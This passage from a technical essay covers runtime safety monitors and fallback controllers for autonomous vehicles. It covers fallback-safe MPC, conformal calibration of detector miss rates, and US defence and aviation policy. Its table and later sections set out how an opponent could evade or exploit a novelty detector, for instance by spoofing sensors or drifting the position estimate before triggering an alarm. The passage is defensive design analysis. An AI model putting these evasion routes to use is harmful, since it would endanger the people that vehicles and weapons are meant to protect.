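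Making the fallback safer helps far more than adjusting the threshold. If a needless fallback caused a loss of 1 unit instead of 5, the opponent would gain only 0.8 by inducing an alarm under the strict threshold. The opponent would then switch to evasion, and the defender's loss would fall from 4 to 2. But no threshold helps much if both kinds of attack nearly always succeed, as they do against many undefended scores.

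### Designs that depend less on the detector

One option is to let the detector add caution but never remove it. For example, a car might have a limit of 50 km/h that does not depend on the detector, and slow to 30 km/h after an alarm. If an opponent evades the detector, the car behaves as it would without one. An induced alarm adds 48 seconds per kilometre, which is a nuisance but much safer than an emergency stop. If a minute of silence instead raised the limit to 70 km/h, evading the detector would nearly double the energy of a collision.

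The milder response also protects less when the alarm is genuine, since slowing to 30 km/h may not be enough if the network has missed an obstacle. Engineers could reserve stronger measures for alarms that an independent sensor confirms.

Another approach is to limit the system's actions regardless of the perception output. Ignoring reaction time, a robot that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 0.4 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, and almost 17 metres from 10 metres per second. At the lower speed, an ultrasonic sensor with a range of half a metre could prevent most collisions even if an attacker had complete control of the camera. The drawback is that the robot has to move slowly on every trip, even when nobody is attacking it.

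Such limits still need some reliable information. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, point out that existing safety filters, which modify unsafe commands, usually assume that the system knows its exact state or has an estimate of known accuracy. When the camera is the only source of that estimate, an attack on the camera also affects the filter. A limit on where a vehicle may operate is likewise only as reliable as the vehicle's position sensor.

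### A fallback that is ready at every moment

Sinha and colleagues accept that some tasks are impossible without learned perception. Their method uses the perception network while it works and ensures that a safe fallback exists if it fails. The method relies on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short sequence of commands, carries out the first and then plans again.

The designers first specify a recovery set, meaning a set of states in which the system can stay safe without the network. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a state, as is an aircraft that has stopped on the runway. They also specify how large a perception error the controller must tolerate. At each time step, the controller then does the following:

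1. It plans a normal route using the network's estimates.
2. It plans a fallback route that reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. This route uses only a separate fallback measurement, such as speed from wheel sensors, and must be safe for every tolerated perception error and every disturbance within known limits.
3. It requires both plans to begin with the same command, and carries out that command.
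4. If an alarm comes at the next step, it continues with the fallback route it has already planned.

The fallback stays available because it shares its first command with the normal plan. Whatever the vehicle does in normal operation is also the first step of a safe escape, so the controller never has to plan one after the camera has failed.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. The controller first kept a landing place on the near side within reach, then slowed down and crossed only once it had found a plan that could reach the far side. A comparison controller that looked for a fallback only after losing its vision crash-landed in the road. Both drones registered the loss of vision immediately, so the simulation did not test how well a detector would recognize it.

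### Calibrating the alarm on recorded failures

Sinha and colleagues adapt conformal calibration to bound a real detector's misses. They calibrate on recorded failures, whereas the version described earlier uses familiar images to bound false alarms. Engineers run the system many times while measuring its true position. For each run in which perception fails, they record the familiarity score when the error first exceeds the tolerated limit.

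Let n be the number of recorded failures and δ the chosen tolerance. With n = 99 and δ = 4%, and ignoring ties, the detector stays silent only if at least 96 of the 99 failures looked less familiar than the current image. The probability that it misses a failure is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV(recorded failures, failures in use)

where TV is again the total variation distance. If new failures come from the same source as the recorded ones, the last term is zero and the limit in the example is 5%. This limit applies to a whole run, since each run contributes only its first failure. The method therefore avoids the problem of correlated video frames. It needs enough failures to learn from, however. To promise a miss rate of 1% without raising an alarm at every step, engineers need at least 100 recorded failures, and for 0.1% they need at least 1,000.

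The main test used a photorealistic flight simulator in which an aircraft taxied down a runway and had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. The network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, and the test added other times of day, rain and snow. An estimate counted as a perception failure if it was wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. The familiarity score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop.

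Sinha and colleagues calibrated the system on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The miss rate stayed below the proven limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero for limits as low as 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the permitted area. In over 80% of the runs in which it stopped, it would otherwise have gone too far from the centre line. The other stops were unnecessary, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to an imperfect score.

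They emphasise that calibration needed far fewer samples than training. The comparison is somewhat generous, because it compares 100 calibration runs with 40,000 training images, and each run contains many images. The result is still useful to a team that wants to move an existing system to a new airport after a few trial runs.

### Which assumptions an opponent can break

The mathematical guarantee holds for perception errors of any size after the alarm, but it depends on several conditions that an opponent may be able to change.

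| Assumption | How an opponent could break it |
|---|---|
| Failures in use resemble the recorded ones | Mislead perception while keeping the familiarity score high |
| The fallback measurement is correct | Falsify the wheel sensors or whichever other sensor supplies it |
| Disturbances stay within known limits | Create a larger one, for example by spilling oil on the runway |
| The recovery set remains safe | Put an obstacle or a threat where the vehicle will stop |

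The first assumption is the easiest to attack, because the opponent only needs to control what the camera records. Suppose that 99% of the recorded failures score below some level and 99% of the failures the opponent causes score above it. The total variation distance between the two groups is then at least 0.98. Adding the 5% from the earlier example gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Engineers could include known attacks among the recorded failures, but the limit would then hold only while the opponent kept using those attacks in the same proportions.

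The fallback route is safe even if the opponent chooses when to trigger the alarm, provided that the perception error has stayed within the tolerated limit until then and the last three assumptions in the table hold. This is an advantage over an emergency stop that engineers have tested only at random moments. The opponent can still end the mission, because the method does not allow a return to normal operation after an alarm.

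An attacker could exploit the proviso by first pushing the position estimate beyond the tolerated error without raising an alarm, then triggering one. The drone would follow a fallback route planned from the wrong position and might land in the road. For the same reason, the alarm has to come no later than the first failure. Waiting for five suspicious frames in a row would reduce false alarms, but the controller would meanwhile replace its last safe plan with plans based on bad estimates.

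### What aviation standards and US defence policy ask for

ASTM International's F3269 standard defines a runtime assurance architecture, and He and colleagues modelled their taxiing system on the November 2021 version. They note that existing certification standards, such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, require rigorous verification and validation. In 2022, however, they described the methods for this as immature for neural networks and said that dedicated standards for learned components were still in development. Following a recognised architecture shows that a system has a monitor and a fallback, but not how often the monitor misses an attack.

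The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) addresses opponents more directly. It requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Weapons that use AI must also be resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, such as ordinary reconnaissance or supply drones.

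The directive's definition of failure includes the effects of jamming, spoofing and decoys, and covers any loss of intended function. A weapon that an opponent can keep in its fallback mode therefore fails too, even if it never hits the wrong target. The directive states that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets. This matches the two columns of the threshold game, although the directive gives no rule for balancing them.

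Other provisions resemble the design alternatives above. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Such a limit could hold regardless of the perception system's output, as long as the opponent cannot falsify the weapon's position. Tests must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the system with new data. Quick reprogramming would help after the opponent introduces new camouflage, although retraining may also change the novelty detector.

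Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before fielding, who check that a monitoring regime can identify changes in the environment, the data inputs and how the system is used. A substantial change in the countermeasures an opponent might use can require a new review. Some defensive weapons under human supervision are exempt from this review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for urgent military need.

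The directive does not specifically require adaptive testing of a runtime monitor. If a weapon's safety depends on a novelty detector, testing the whole weapon against adaptive adversaries should arguably include attacks aimed at the detector. But the directive does not specify how much the simulated opponent should know, how many attacks to try or what miss rate is acceptable. A programme could decide that an opponent with full knowledge of the network is not "realistic and practicable", even though an opponent might get that knowledge from a captured unit.

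It is unclear whether the 2023 text is still in force. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it as the latest version. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. No new text appears to be public.

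CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the larger change of treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would make it clearer that the directive's testing requirements apply to the perception network and its monitor, even when the software runs separately from the drone or missile.

Practice may also fall short of policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages such monitoring.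 Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The survey covered monitoring in general, so it does not show how many projects use a novelty detector or have tested one against an opponent.
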